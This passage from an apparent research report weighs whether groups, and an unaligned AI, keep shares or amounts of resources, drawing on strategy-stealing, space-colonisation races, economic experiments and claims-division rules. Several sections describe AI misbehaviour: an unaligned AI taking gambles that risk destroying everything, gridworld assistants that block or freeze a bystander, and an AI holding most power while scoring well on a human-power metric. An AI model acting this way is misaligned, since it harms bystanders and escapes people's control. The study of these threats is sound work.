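Christiano's 2019 post had already listed threats and recklessness among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. A party could threaten to destroy value, for example by causing human extinction, to gain bargaining power, and it is hard to predict how such bargaining would end. A party might also accept larger risks to everyone than others would.

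Lukas Finnveden sorted the list in a comment on the post. Some of the failures arise because flexible influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others. It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose achievement is easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. Other failures arise because people want things besides flexible influence, such as staying alive and staying in touch with the world without going insane. A group can lose share for these reasons even if the total stays fixed.

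Threats and recklessness form a separate category because they can change the total, which Taylor's theorem holds fixed. Finnveden adds two cases to it. Some groups may want others to have less, so they would shrink the total on purpose. Small groups also have less reason than large ones to contribute to things that benefit everybody, such as a lower risk of extinction, so they may gain a disproportionately large share of the resources by leaving this to others.

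To see how recklessness works, suppose an unaligned AI and 99 human groups have 1 unit each. Any of the hundred can take a gamble that gives it an extra half unit but adds a 1% chance of destroying everything. The AI has good reason to gamble, because its expected amount rises from 1 to about 1.49. For the humans as a whole, one such gamble is a bad bet, because a 1% chance of losing 99 units outweighs a gain of half a unit.

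| | Chance that everyone survives | Human share if they survive | Expected human amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI gambles | 99% | 98.5% | 98 |
| All 99 human groups copy it | 37% | 99% | 54 |

The humans can keep their share at 99% by copying the AI's gamble, but a hundred separate gambles leave only a 37% chance that anything will remain to be shared. If they hold back, they lose half a percentage point of their share and almost nothing else, so tolerating one such lapse does them little harm. If the AI can repeat the gamble indefinitely, the small losses of share add up, and the humans face a growing risk that they didn't choose. Christiano's point that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it is more useful here than any rule about shares.

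The total can also depend on how the parties divide it, even if nobody destroys anything. Dai's example in the 2026 thread was black holes, which could absorb the waste heat of computing. The entropy a black hole can absorb increases with the square of its mass. If two parties with one unit of mass each build separate black holes, each black hole has a capacity of 1. If they pool the mass, they get one black hole with a capacity of 4. Each party has 50% of the total either way, but pooling raises each party's capacity from 1 to 2.

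Dai also mentioned a more ordinary failure, which was not having managed to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies.

One participant in the thread replied that only two of Christiano's eleven cases depend on a changing total, so Dai's games explain only a small part of the list. That is a fair point, but those two cases matter most for choosing between an amount and a share.

### Burning the cosmic commons

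Dai's best evidence that a real race could be wasteful was Robin Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), written 28 years earlier. In it, Hanson asked how colonists would behave at the edge of a civilisation that had been spreading between the stars for a very long time.

In his model, a "seed" (a spacecraft that can start a colony) lands at an "oasis" such as a star, where the colony grows and then launches more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because it seems hard to enforce property rights against ships travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. Colonists have different values, and each colony is free to act on its own. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be the descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever the founders intended.

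The amount of waste follows from a simple piece of accounting. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and it takes *A* launches for one seed to survive the journey, the number of successful new colonies is

*G = N ÷ A*

Hanson shows that *G* must equal one at a stable frontier. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive. Its descendants could launch sooner or fly farther, lose more seeds on the way, and still have enough survivors to keep going. They would pull ahead of everyone else and replace the original colonists at the frontier. The process stops only when a single seed out of the 1,000 survives. Frontier colonies grow enormously and lose nearly all the seeds they send out.

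The same reasoning applies to making colonists' seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the death rate at every point along the way raises the survival rate to its square root, one in a million. A colony would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Colonists who fall behind the frontier keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling and building anything that lasts. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The resources that can support fast growth are used up, but those that are slow to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass, may survive.

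That would let patient groups follow more slowly and use what the first wave ignored. Hanson calculates that a wave moving at 79% of the leaders' speed would cover about half as much space in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance. He acknowledges that the paper doesn't examine these slower waves in much depth, and he also leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies.

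This model has both of Carlsmith's problems. Colonists who would rather go slowly, but race because others do, are in negative-sum competition and could in principle agree to stop. The selection process also favours colonists who care only about staying at the frontier, and they would refuse to stop. People with other plans for the stars can keep up only by racing just as hard and putting off their plans until the frontier has moved on. This is the strategy-stealing assumption in its purest form. It may well preserve their share, but by then the race will have burned much of the resources they planned to use.

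Dai had raised the possibility of enforcing property rights with Hanson before the paper was finished. In an email of March 1998, Hanson replied that without property rights, colonists would already be moving at the highest sustainable speed, so any rule that worked would slow them down. Catching a cheat, he argued, would take resources that increase roughly exponentially with the cheat's head start. Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area would have to do the enforcing. A decade later, Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

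### How much would a race to the stars burn?

Greenblatt doubts that the race would use up much. He thinks that if people had almost completely solved AI alignment, those who care about long-run resources would be competing for a nearly fixed total. He allows for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. His impression is that a civilisation could send an absurd number of probes at nearly the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more resources wouldn't help. He adds that he hasn't looked into this seriously and might be totally wrong.

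Dai first objected that the energy a probe needs increases without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light, so rivals could always burn more energy to arrive sooner. Another participant replied that once a probe is travelling at 0.999… of light speed, adding another nine hardly matters. Dai accepted that this objection wasn't conclusive.

Calculations by Anders Sandberg let us put numbers on this exchange. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes a civilisation that can convert mass perfectly into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, they reach a speed of

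*v = c × √(1 − f²)*

where *c* is the speed of light. The last column below ignores the expansion of space.

| Mass used per kilogram of probe | Speed compared with light | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.866 | 155 million years |
| 10 kg | 0.995 | 5 million years |
| 100 kg | 0.99995 | 50,000 years |

Using 100 kilograms of mass instead of 10 gets the probe there about 5 million years sooner. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion per year, a delay of 5 million years loses only 0.1% of what a civilisation could reach, so a party with no rivals wouldn't use the extra mass. If a rival was heading for the same galaxy, the extra speed might matter a great deal, since arriving second could mean getting nothing. As in an arms race, the advantage could be decisive for each party even though it is worth almost nothing to the parties as a group.

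Sandberg finds that other physical limits would probably cut this race short. A probe must slow down on arrival. Even with a perfect engine, it needs to be about 4 times as heavy as its payload to stop from 0.866 of light speed and about 20 times as heavy to stop from 0.995. By his formula, a probe with a fusion rocket would need to be about 64,000 times as heavy as its payload at the lower speed. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation, and would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at a speed slightly higher than the one in the second row of the table. Long, thin probes could go faster. Dust also limits speed, though shielding can raise that limit.

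Sandberg estimates that the mass and energy of just one solar system could send more than 5 million kilograms of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. He concludes that his analysis doesn't support the view that settling space would waste significant resources. The exceptions are journeys so dangerous that they require huge numbers of spare probes, and races between rivals who have already reached the speed limit. In such a race, each side might launch extra probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one arrives first.

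Shares can shift even when little is wasted. If two groups start together and know each other's plans, the richer one can send probes to all the same places slightly faster and claim everything, so a group with 49% of the resources could end up with none of the stars. Secrecy or patience can change this. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by the direct route, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars and then dashes to the target, it can arrive after 214 years.

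### One launch or many

Dai's two-galaxy model can also support Greenblatt's view. If the prize is *V* galaxies instead of one, equal players burn *V* ÷ 4 each, up to *V* = 2, where they burn the whole galaxy they started with between them. They have nothing more to burn for a larger prize, so a race for a billion galaxies wastes about a billionth of the total. Dai's version loses 25% because the prize is the same size as what the players start with.

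The number of rounds in the race is therefore crucial. If everyone launches once, directly at the final targets, the parties can burn only their starting resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) describes settlement of this kind, with probes going straight from one solar system to other galaxies. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so the resources of each new colony become fuel for the next stage. Sandberg uses this difference to explain why the two models disagree. Selection has time to work over many generations of colonists, which a few long jumps don't provide.

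In the thread, Dai argued that there would be many rounds of competition. There might be a distance, say ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies, beyond which a direct launch isn't competitive. Colonists might also be able to harvest a star quickly by feeding it to small black holes, instead of collecting its light over billions of years. Colonies in the middle would then have plenty of unclaimed targets within range and the means to race for them, by sending more ships, including warships, if they couldn't send faster ones. The participant who had shared Greenblatt's guess expected harvesting to take so long that the frontier would be far away by the time anyone had new energy to spend.

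The dispute comes down to physical facts that nobody yet knows.

| Question | Little waste if | Much waste if |
|---|---|---|
| How far can a probe usefully travel without stopping? | Across most of the reachable universe | Only to nearby galaxies |
| How soon can a colony burn its star? | After the frontier has moved on | Soon enough to join the race |
| What limits a probe's speed? | Dust, radiation or braking, at a speed that is cheap to reach | Only the available energy |
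| Does sending more ships win more territory? | No, because the first arrival can hold it | Yes, by better odds or by force |

The last question also matters after the race, because a war over settled galaxies could destroy far more than a race for empty ones. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a claimed galaxy, since the defender could destroy its resources before the invader got them. The threat of destruction, which gave B everything in the button game, protects existing holdings here, but it wouldn't deter an invader that doesn't want the resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders have the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the world's potential value by roughly 20%. The same commenter thought there was around a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. If it could, even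 a party with a tiny share could threaten everyone.

A race between the stars may never happen. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a single actor is more likely to gain control earlier, either on Earth or by surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of orbiting solar panels. Rivals building swarms could also waste resources to gain share. Each party could shade another's panels by building closer to the Sun, so they might keep moving inwards until their panels overheated or melted. They would use more and more resources to divide the same solar output.

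Sandberg's reassurance also has a limit, because groups that have spread over great distances can no longer enforce agreements. Bad rules, or none, at the time of departure could therefore lead to major waste later. He argues that most of the value of resources comes from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. If that is even roughly right, a party that could safely keep 1% of the resources until then would get vastly more value than a party that won all of them but had to use them at once.

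## Experiments, surveys and historical records

The models so far rest on assumptions about what the parties want. Researchers can ask people whether they would accept less in order to rank higher than others, or have them make that choice with real money.

### More, or more than others

The best-known survey is *Is More Always Better?* (1998), by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. They asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, the choice was between earning $50,000 a year while other people earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while other people earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others. Relative standing mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

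Prices are the same in both worlds, which removes the most practical reason to care about other people's incomes, namely competition for land and other things in fixed supply. Respondents who accepted that prices were the same and still chose $50,000 wanted standing for its own sake.

The figure of one half probably doesn't hold for people in general. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany, whereas most earlier surveys had used small classes or people who were easy to reach. One question offered the German respondents €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the first, though it meant giving up a quarter of the larger income instead of half. Part of the difference may come from letting respondents say they had no preference.

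For leisure, 25.3% preferred to be ahead of others and 50.5% preferred the larger amount. For debt, only 16.4% chose a larger debt that was still smaller than other people's. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose standing than amount. People who said they compare themselves with others more often were more likely to choose standing. For income, the likelihood rose by about four percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the questions measure what they are meant to. Behringer and colleagues suspect that some people chose the larger income because they were short of money, so richer respondents might care more about standing.

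In France, Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, got results mostly similar to Solnick and Hemenway's. The ranking of goods by how much relative position matters is less certain. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, another survey experiment, found that people care about their relative position even for holidays and insurance, and about absolute amounts even for cars and housing.

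Concern for standing can also change how people use their time. In *Keeping Up by Working More*, Obst (2025) asked university students to choose between a higher income and shorter hours. The share choosing the higher income was 36% when the choice didn't affect their income relative to others, and 47% when it did. If everyone works longer for this reason, they all lose leisure without improving their relative position.

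### Rank and well-being

People may not choose in a survey what would make them satisfied. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) used Gallup polls of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries to compare income with income rank, a person's position in the national distribution. The two are nearly impossible to separate within one country, because their average correlation is 0.97. Pooling the countries lowers the correlation to 0.50, since a middling income in a rich country would be a high one in a poor country.

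When the analysis included both income rank and absolute income, moving from the bottom of the national distribution to the top was associated with a rise of 0.97 points on a life-evaluation scale that runs up to 10. Absolute income had no statistically significant association of its own. The distance between incomes hardly mattered either. Someone who earned $20,000 seemed no less satisfied if two richer people earned $40,000 and $50,000 than if they earned $30,000 and $40,000, although the first case gives that person a smaller share of the three people's combined income.

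This is evidence for rank, not for share. It's weaker evidence against absolute income than it first appears, because the analysis controls for differences between countries, and those include much of what a rich society offers, such as good roads and hospitals. Without these controls, absolute income does matter. People in the richest quarter of countries rate their lives about two points higher than people in the poorest quarter, twice the gap between the top and bottom ranks. The result for rank also disappears when the researchers adjust incomes for household size. The link between rank and well-being was about 80% weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement, so it may depend on how a society works. All of these are correlations, which can't show that raising someone's rank would make that person happier.

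### Paying to make others poorer

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment in which people had to spend their own money to act on their preferences, unlike in a survey. Most of the experiment took place at Warwick University, with 116 participants in groups of four who could not see one another. Players first won money by betting. The computer then openly gave two of the four extra money, based only on the alphabetical order of their surnames. These two then had about £11 on average, and the others about £6. Finally, each player could secretly "burn" the others' money by paying between 2p and 25p for each pound destroyed. Players could not take one another's money, so a player who wanted only to end up with as much money as possible would burn nothing.

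Burning other players' money reduces a player's own amount but can raise their share. Suppose the four players have £11, £11, £6 and £6, and one of the poorer players spends £1 to burn £10 of the others' money, at a price of 10p per pound. That player's amount falls from £6 to £5, but the total falls from £34 to £23, so their share rises from 18% to 22%.

In the experiment, 62.5% of the players paid to burn other players' money, and players lost nearly half their earnings to burning on average. The proportion who burned didn't depend on the price, but the amount they burned was a little over 40% lower at 25p than at the lower prices. The richest players lost the most. Poorer players especially targeted money that others had been given rather than won, which suggests they cared about fairness as well as position.

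Some of the richer players may have burned in self-defence. One who was well ahead expected to be a target and so burned first. The payments also had a flaw. About 30% of burners ended with a negative balance, which the researchers raised to zero, so burning was free for anyone who expected to lose everything. However, players who hadn't burned went bankrupt about as often, and Zizzo and Oswald found no sign that the flaw had distorted the results.

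Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to separate the motives for destroying another person's money. Each of 300 students had 60 Czech crowns and could destroy 30 of a partner's at no cost. The students also said what they would do if they knew the partner's choice, and could burn the money of a richer person who could do nothing to them.

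| Behaviour | Proportion of students |
|---|---|
| Never burned | 45.3% |
| Burned only in response to burning | 45% |
| Burned to make holdings more equal | 6% |
| Always burned | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | 2% |

Hardly anyone would harm a peaceful partner just to get ahead. Nearly half would burn if they expected their partner to, so either mutual restraint or mutual destruction could persist. This behavior is closer to the arms races in the previous section than to envy.

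The two experiments differ in that Warwick's players started with unequal and visibly unfair holdings. In Zizzo (2000), *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, one version carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, which removed any reason to strike first. The results were broadly similar to Warwick's, so fear of retaliation can't fully explain Warwick's results.

Many experiments since have found destruction, but at lower rates. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. Participants destroyed others' income in about 30% of their opportunities to do so, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible. They did it less often when the procedure for distributing money was fair. The rate varied with context, from 14% of decisions in games about cooperation to 60% in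 games designed to resemble feuds. In money-burning games like Warwick's, participants destroyed an average of 15% of the maximum, according to the appendix, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*.

Not all of this destruction reflects a wish for a larger share. In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), people paid to raise others' incomes as well as to lower them, and someone who wanted only to get ahead would never pay to raise a rival's income. But *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* found that people destroyed more money when they were ahead than when they were behind, the opposite of what a wish for equality would predict. The pattern reversed when the researchers described the same choices as creating money instead of destroying it. Because these preferences depend on how the choice is described, they are a poor basis for predicting how people will divide anything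 important.

### Control in simulated worlds

Flexible influence depends on money, which is easy to count, and on what a person's actions can bring about. AI researchers have tried to measure the effects actions can have in small simulated worlds.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) studies an assistant that helps one person, the user, while a bystander nearby pursues their own goals. It measures a person's influence by *mutual information*, which is how much an observer learns about what happens next from knowing the person's actions. If someone is equally likely to go left or right, and the two moves lead to different situations, that person's influence is one bit. If both moves lead to the same situation, it is zero. The measure doesn't require knowing anyone's goals, so it suits people who haven't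 settled theirs.

Each world was a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained assistants either to raise the user's influence or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's influence over the next three moves with what it would have been under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the proportion of 100 random layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than the random one would have.

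| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's influence | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant was told to harm the bystander. In some layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal or built a narrow passage and blocked it. The 96% came from an assistant that froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant in the other column already expected random movement, so it had less reason to stop it.

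In most layouts of the last two rows of the middle column, the bystander kept at least as much influence as under the random assistant, so these figures don't mean that influence is a fixed stock. They do depend on what the trained assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves it there because freeing it wouldn't help the user. This counts as a loss compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes free it by moving the box, but not compared with having no assistant.

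The researchers also trained the assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, this training raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The bystanders in these tests followed fixed rules, whereas real people would presumably object or find a way around the assistant.

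Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an absolute measure of human power as an objective for AI. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability *V* that the person could achieve it. It then calculates

*X = Σ Vᶻ* and *power = log₂ X*

where *z* is greater than one, to favour reliable options. *X* is roughly the number of goals the person can choose among. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has one bit of power. With *z* = 2, someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further goals, has an *X* of 4 × ¼ = 1, and so no power at all.

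Adding up everyone's power would let an AI offset one person's ruin by giving more power to someone else. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine the individual figures in a way that gives most weight to people with little power. In the simplest version, the AI tries to minimize the sum of *1 ÷ X* over all people. Here is how it would rank three situations for two people, Ann and Ben.

| Ann's options | Ben's options | Total power in bits | Sum of *1 ÷ X* | Rank |
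|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 0.101 | Best |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.250 | Middle |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11 | 0.501 | Worst |

Equality scores higher than the last row, although equality's total is much smaller. But it scores lower than the first row, where Ann has only 1% of the options instead of half. The measure therefore penalizes inequality but doesn't protect anyone's share. It also leaves out the AI's own power. An AI could control nearly everything and still score well if people could reliably get it to do what they chose, though their power would then last only as long as the AI cooperated.

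*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a combined measure of this kind could also serve as a constraint that forbids the AI from letting human power fall below its starting level. This is the rule of preserving an amount, and the paper acknowledges that there may be no plan that satisfies it. It also warns that any such measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, so an AI shouldn't fully maximize it.

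### Do fortunes keep their share?

Historical records cover far larger stakes. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu argued that great fortunes erode quickly as heirs spend them, divide them, give them away and pay tax on them. Their main evidence was the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the richest Americans. Of the 400 people on the first list, in 1982, only 34 were still on the list in 2014.

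People can drop off the list without becoming poorer, however. Getting on it took about $75 million in 1982 and $1.55 billion in 2014. A $75 million fortune that grew by 8% a year would have reached about $880 million by 2014, nearly five times its original value after inflation, but its owner would have dropped off the list long before then. The list measures rank, and it shows that a rank near the top is hard to keep.

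Magazine rankings of wealth count individuals. If a founder divides a fortune equally among four children, and each of them does the same, every grandchild gets a sixteenth, though the family still has all of it. Thomas Piketty objected that the magazines find entrepreneurs more easily than heirs, whose wealth is often spread over many relatives and investments. Someone who wants a set of values to keep its influence would need to know whether the sixteen grandchildren would use the money for the same purposes.

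Institutions avoid the problem of heirs. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that large American university endowments earned high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that the largest earned the most. He attributed this to better managers and a wider range of investments. An endowment is the closest thing in these records to a patient investor who never dies, although donors keep adding to it and thirty years is a short time.

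Much longer records exist for Florence, where the economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared taxpayers of 1427 with those of 2011 who had the same surnames. They found that a small advantage had survived for almost six centuries. The elasticity for earnings was about 0.04, so ancestors who earned ten times as much as others had descendants who earned about 10% more. A family could have stayed slightly above the average while losing nearly all its lead. The comparison leaves out families that moved away or whose names died out.

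None of these records includes an economy in which capital can replace workers, so past erosion may be a poor guide to one.

### Russian vouchers

Russia tried distributing equal claims on a very large stock of wealth. From October 1992, every citizen could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Many sold cheaply at a time of extreme inflation, when they needed money and had little idea what the shares would be worth. Within a decade a few people controlled many of the most valuable companies.

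The equal start didn't last, which is why some people now propose claims that nobody can sell. But voucher sales were only part of the cause. A ban on them wouldn't have stopped most companies from choosing an option that let their managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares. It also wouldn't have prevented a separate scheme, begun in 1995, in which the government borrowed from a few bankers against its stakes in large oil and metal companies and never repaid the loans.

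Keeping a share would not have protected its value either. Russian output fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s, and someone who kept shares in a factory that closed lost everything they were worth, even though their percentage stake never changed. For a family short of food, selling the privatization voucher may have been the right choice. We can't judge that from later prices, because people tend to remember the shares that made somebody rich.

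### Shares of national power

Political scientists have long measured the power of states by share. The standard index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War project calculates for each year since 1816. It averages a state's share of the world total in six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

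The scores of all states therefore add up to one. The index makes power zero-sum by construction, so it can't serve as evidence that power is zero-sum in reality. If a state doubles its steel production while the world's triples, the steel part of its score drops by a third. The scores also depend on which states the project counts. China joined the list only in 1860, which lowered every other state's share of the counted population that year.

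By 2007, CINC gave China about 20% of world capability and the United States about 14%. *The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that this kind of index exaggerates the power of poor, populous countries because it counts what a state has without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. It proposes multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of what is left over.

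Suppose one country has a billion people who produce $1,000 each, and another has 100 million who produce $8,000 each. The first has the larger GDP, at $1 trillion against $800 billion, but the second is more than six times as powerful by Beckley's measure. He tested the measures on two centuries of disputes and wars, and his predicted the winner better than GDP or CINC did. It also fits cases such as the Opium Wars, in which Britain defeated China even though China had a much larger economy.

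This doesn't show that amounts predict victory better than shares, because the world total cancels out when two opponents are compared. A state with 10% of anything has twice as much as a state with 5%, whatever the total. CINC did worse because of what it counts. Beckley's result is a warning for any plan to preserve resources, because a party could keep its share of the gross total while its own upkeep used up everything it could have put to other purposes. Checking which side scored higher also can't show whether the ratio or the gap between the scores decided the war, which was the difference between Hirshleifer's two formulas.

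All of these records over-represent parties that lasted long enough to be counted. A study of old surnames or long-lived endowments starts with survivors, and a state drops out of the index when a neighbour absorbs it. The experiments don't have this problem, because researchers can follow every player to the end, but the Warwick sessions lasted about 45 minutes and the better-off players had around £11 at stake.

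## Rules for dividing gains and losses, and what they assume

Participants in the money-burning experiments destroyed less when the procedure for distributing money was fair, but people can disagree about which procedures are fair. When a total shrinks or grows, keeping every share constant is one way to divide the loss or gain. Economists have worked out what someone must assume to prefer it to the other ways.

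They usually start from the *claims problem*, in which several parties have claims on a resource and there is too little of it to meet them all. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of such problems to Barry O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), which came out as a journal article in 1982. A rule for the problem must give each party an award between zero and its claim, and the awards must add up to whatever is available. Here, a party's claim is the amount it held at the *baseline*, the distribution on some chosen date. (Whether that distribution was just is a separate moral question.)

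### One loss and one gain

Suppose A holds 100 units and B holds 300, and a disaster cuts the total from 400 to 200. In the formulas below, *c* is a party's claim, and *λ* is whatever number makes the awards add up to 200.

- The *proportional rule* awards each party *λ × c*, the same fraction of its claim.
- The *equal-awards rule* awards the smaller of *c* and *λ*. Everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim.
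- The *equal-losses rule* awards *c − λ*, or zero if that is negative. Everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than they had.

If the total instead rises to 800, the proportional rule works as before. An egalitarian can either make the final amounts as equal as possible without taking anything from anyone, or divide the extra 400 units equally.

| Rule | A and B after the fall to 200 | A and B after the rise to 800 |
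|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 and 150 | 200 and 600 |
| Equal amounts, as far as possible | 100 and 100 | 400 and 400 |
| Equal losses or equal gains | 0 and 200 | 300 and 500 |

Only the proportional rule keeps A's share at 25%. In the loss, equal awards preserve A's amount, and equal losses preserve the gap of 200 units between the parties. That gap determines the odds in Hirshleifer's difference form of contest. If his constant *k* is 0.01 and both sides commit everything they have, B has an 88% chance of beating A before the disaster. Equal losses leave that chance unchanged, but a proportional division lowers it to 73%. In the ratio form, the odds stay the same after a proportional division but not after equal losses.

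How to divide a gain depends partly on where it came from. Moulin (2002), in *Fair Distribution*, imagines a pianist who earned $50,000 a year and a violinist who earned $100,000. They form a duo and make $210,000. A proportional division gives them $70,000 and $140,000. Dividing the $60,000 surplus equally gives them $80,000 and $130,000, and dividing everything equally gives them $105,000 each. Proportional division is plausible if their old salaries indicate what each contributes to the duo, as they might for a famous singer and an unknown accompanist. If the two contributions can't be separated, the old salaries don't indicate how much of the money each musician produced.

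If A and B each doubled their holdings through their own investments, their growth was already proportional and there is nothing left to divide. If the extra 400 units came from a deal that needed both parties' consent, their original holdings are weak evidence about who created the gain.

### Axioms behind the rules

Economists compare rules by writing down *axioms*, properties they think a rule should have, and proving which rules have all of them.

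Thomson reports a 2002 result by Carmen Herrero and Antonio Villar that derives the equal-awards rule from two axioms. One protects small claims. It requires that a party get its whole claim if there would be enough for everyone once every larger claim was cut down to the size of that party's. A qualifies, because cutting B's claim to 100 brings total claims down to the 200 units available. This axiom gives a party that needs only a modest amount much more than a constant share does.

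The other axiom, *composition down*, concerns losses that come in stages. Suppose the total falls to 300 and later to 200. The axiom requires that using the first-stage awards as claims in the second stage give the same result as dividing the 200 units directly. Equal awards meets this requirement here. It gives A and B 100 and 200 units in the first stage and 100 each in the second, and dividing the 200 units directly also gives them 100 each.

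Mirror images of these axioms produce the equal-losses rule. Under one of them, a claim that is small enough compared with the shortfall gets nothing, which is hard to accept if the claim is somebody's livelihood. Moulin finds equal losses implausible for the musicians, since the pianist could go unpaid. He finds them appealing for rationing insulin, on the assumption that the same shortfall in units harms every patient equally. That assumption looks doubtful when the rule leaves one patient with no insulin.

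Another rule comes from a passage in the Talmud about two people holding a garment, one of whom claims all of it and the other half. The second person concedes half to the first, so they split only the disputed half equally, which leaves the first with three-quarters and the second with one-quarter. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, used this principle to explain a much more puzzling passage about three creditors, to whom a dead man owed 100, 200 and 300.

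| Estate | Creditor owed 100 | Creditor owed 200 | Creditor owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Equal division explains the top row and proportional division explains the bottom one, but neither explains the middle. Aumann and Maschler showed that in every row, any two creditors divide their combined award as they would divide a contested garment. When the estate is less than half the total debt, the general rule equalises awards, with each creditor's award capped at half the claim. When the estate is more than half, the rule equalises losses, with the same cap. They suggest that the rule changes at half because creditors who recover less than that have written off the debt and are glad of whatever they get, while those who recover more think about what is missing.

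For A and B, the Talmud's rule gives 50 and 150 units, the same as the proportional rule, but only because the disaster halved the total. If 300 units were left, it would give them 50 and 250 instead of 75 and 225. It also violates composition down. If the total then fell to 200 and the parties used 50 and 250 as their claims, they would get 25 and 175 instead of the 50 and 150 that their original claims would give them. The Talmud's rule therefore requires a record of the original holdings, whereas the proportional rule needs only the current ones.

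The proportional rule also gives the same answer whether the parties think they are dividing what is left or what they have lost. Equal division can give different answers, because the same party can receive 100 units under equal awards and nothing under equal losses.

### Merging and splitting claims

The best-known argument for proportional division is about who counts as a party. Suppose B registers as three separate parties with 100 units each before anyone divides the remaining 200 units.

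| Rule | B gets as one party | B gets as three parties |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 150 | 150 |
| Equal awards | 100 | 150 |
| Equal losses | 200 | 150 |

Under equal awards, B gains 50 units by splitting. Under equal losses, three parties that started out separate would gain 50 by merging.

The effect can be large when there is a large gain to divide. Suppose Christiano's 99 human groups and one AI start with 1 unit each, and the total grows to 1,000. If the hundred parties divide the extra 900 equally, each ends up with 10 units, so the humans have 990. If the humans count as one party, with everyone's starting resources and contributions unchanged, the two sides get 450 extra units each, leaving the humans with 549 and the AI with 451.

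de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proves that the proportional rule is the only one under which no group can ever gain by merging its claims and no party can ever gain by splitting its own. The proof has four steps.

1. A party's award depends only on its own claim, the sum of all claims and the amount available. If all the other parties merged, their combined award couldn't change, so the remaining party's award couldn't either.
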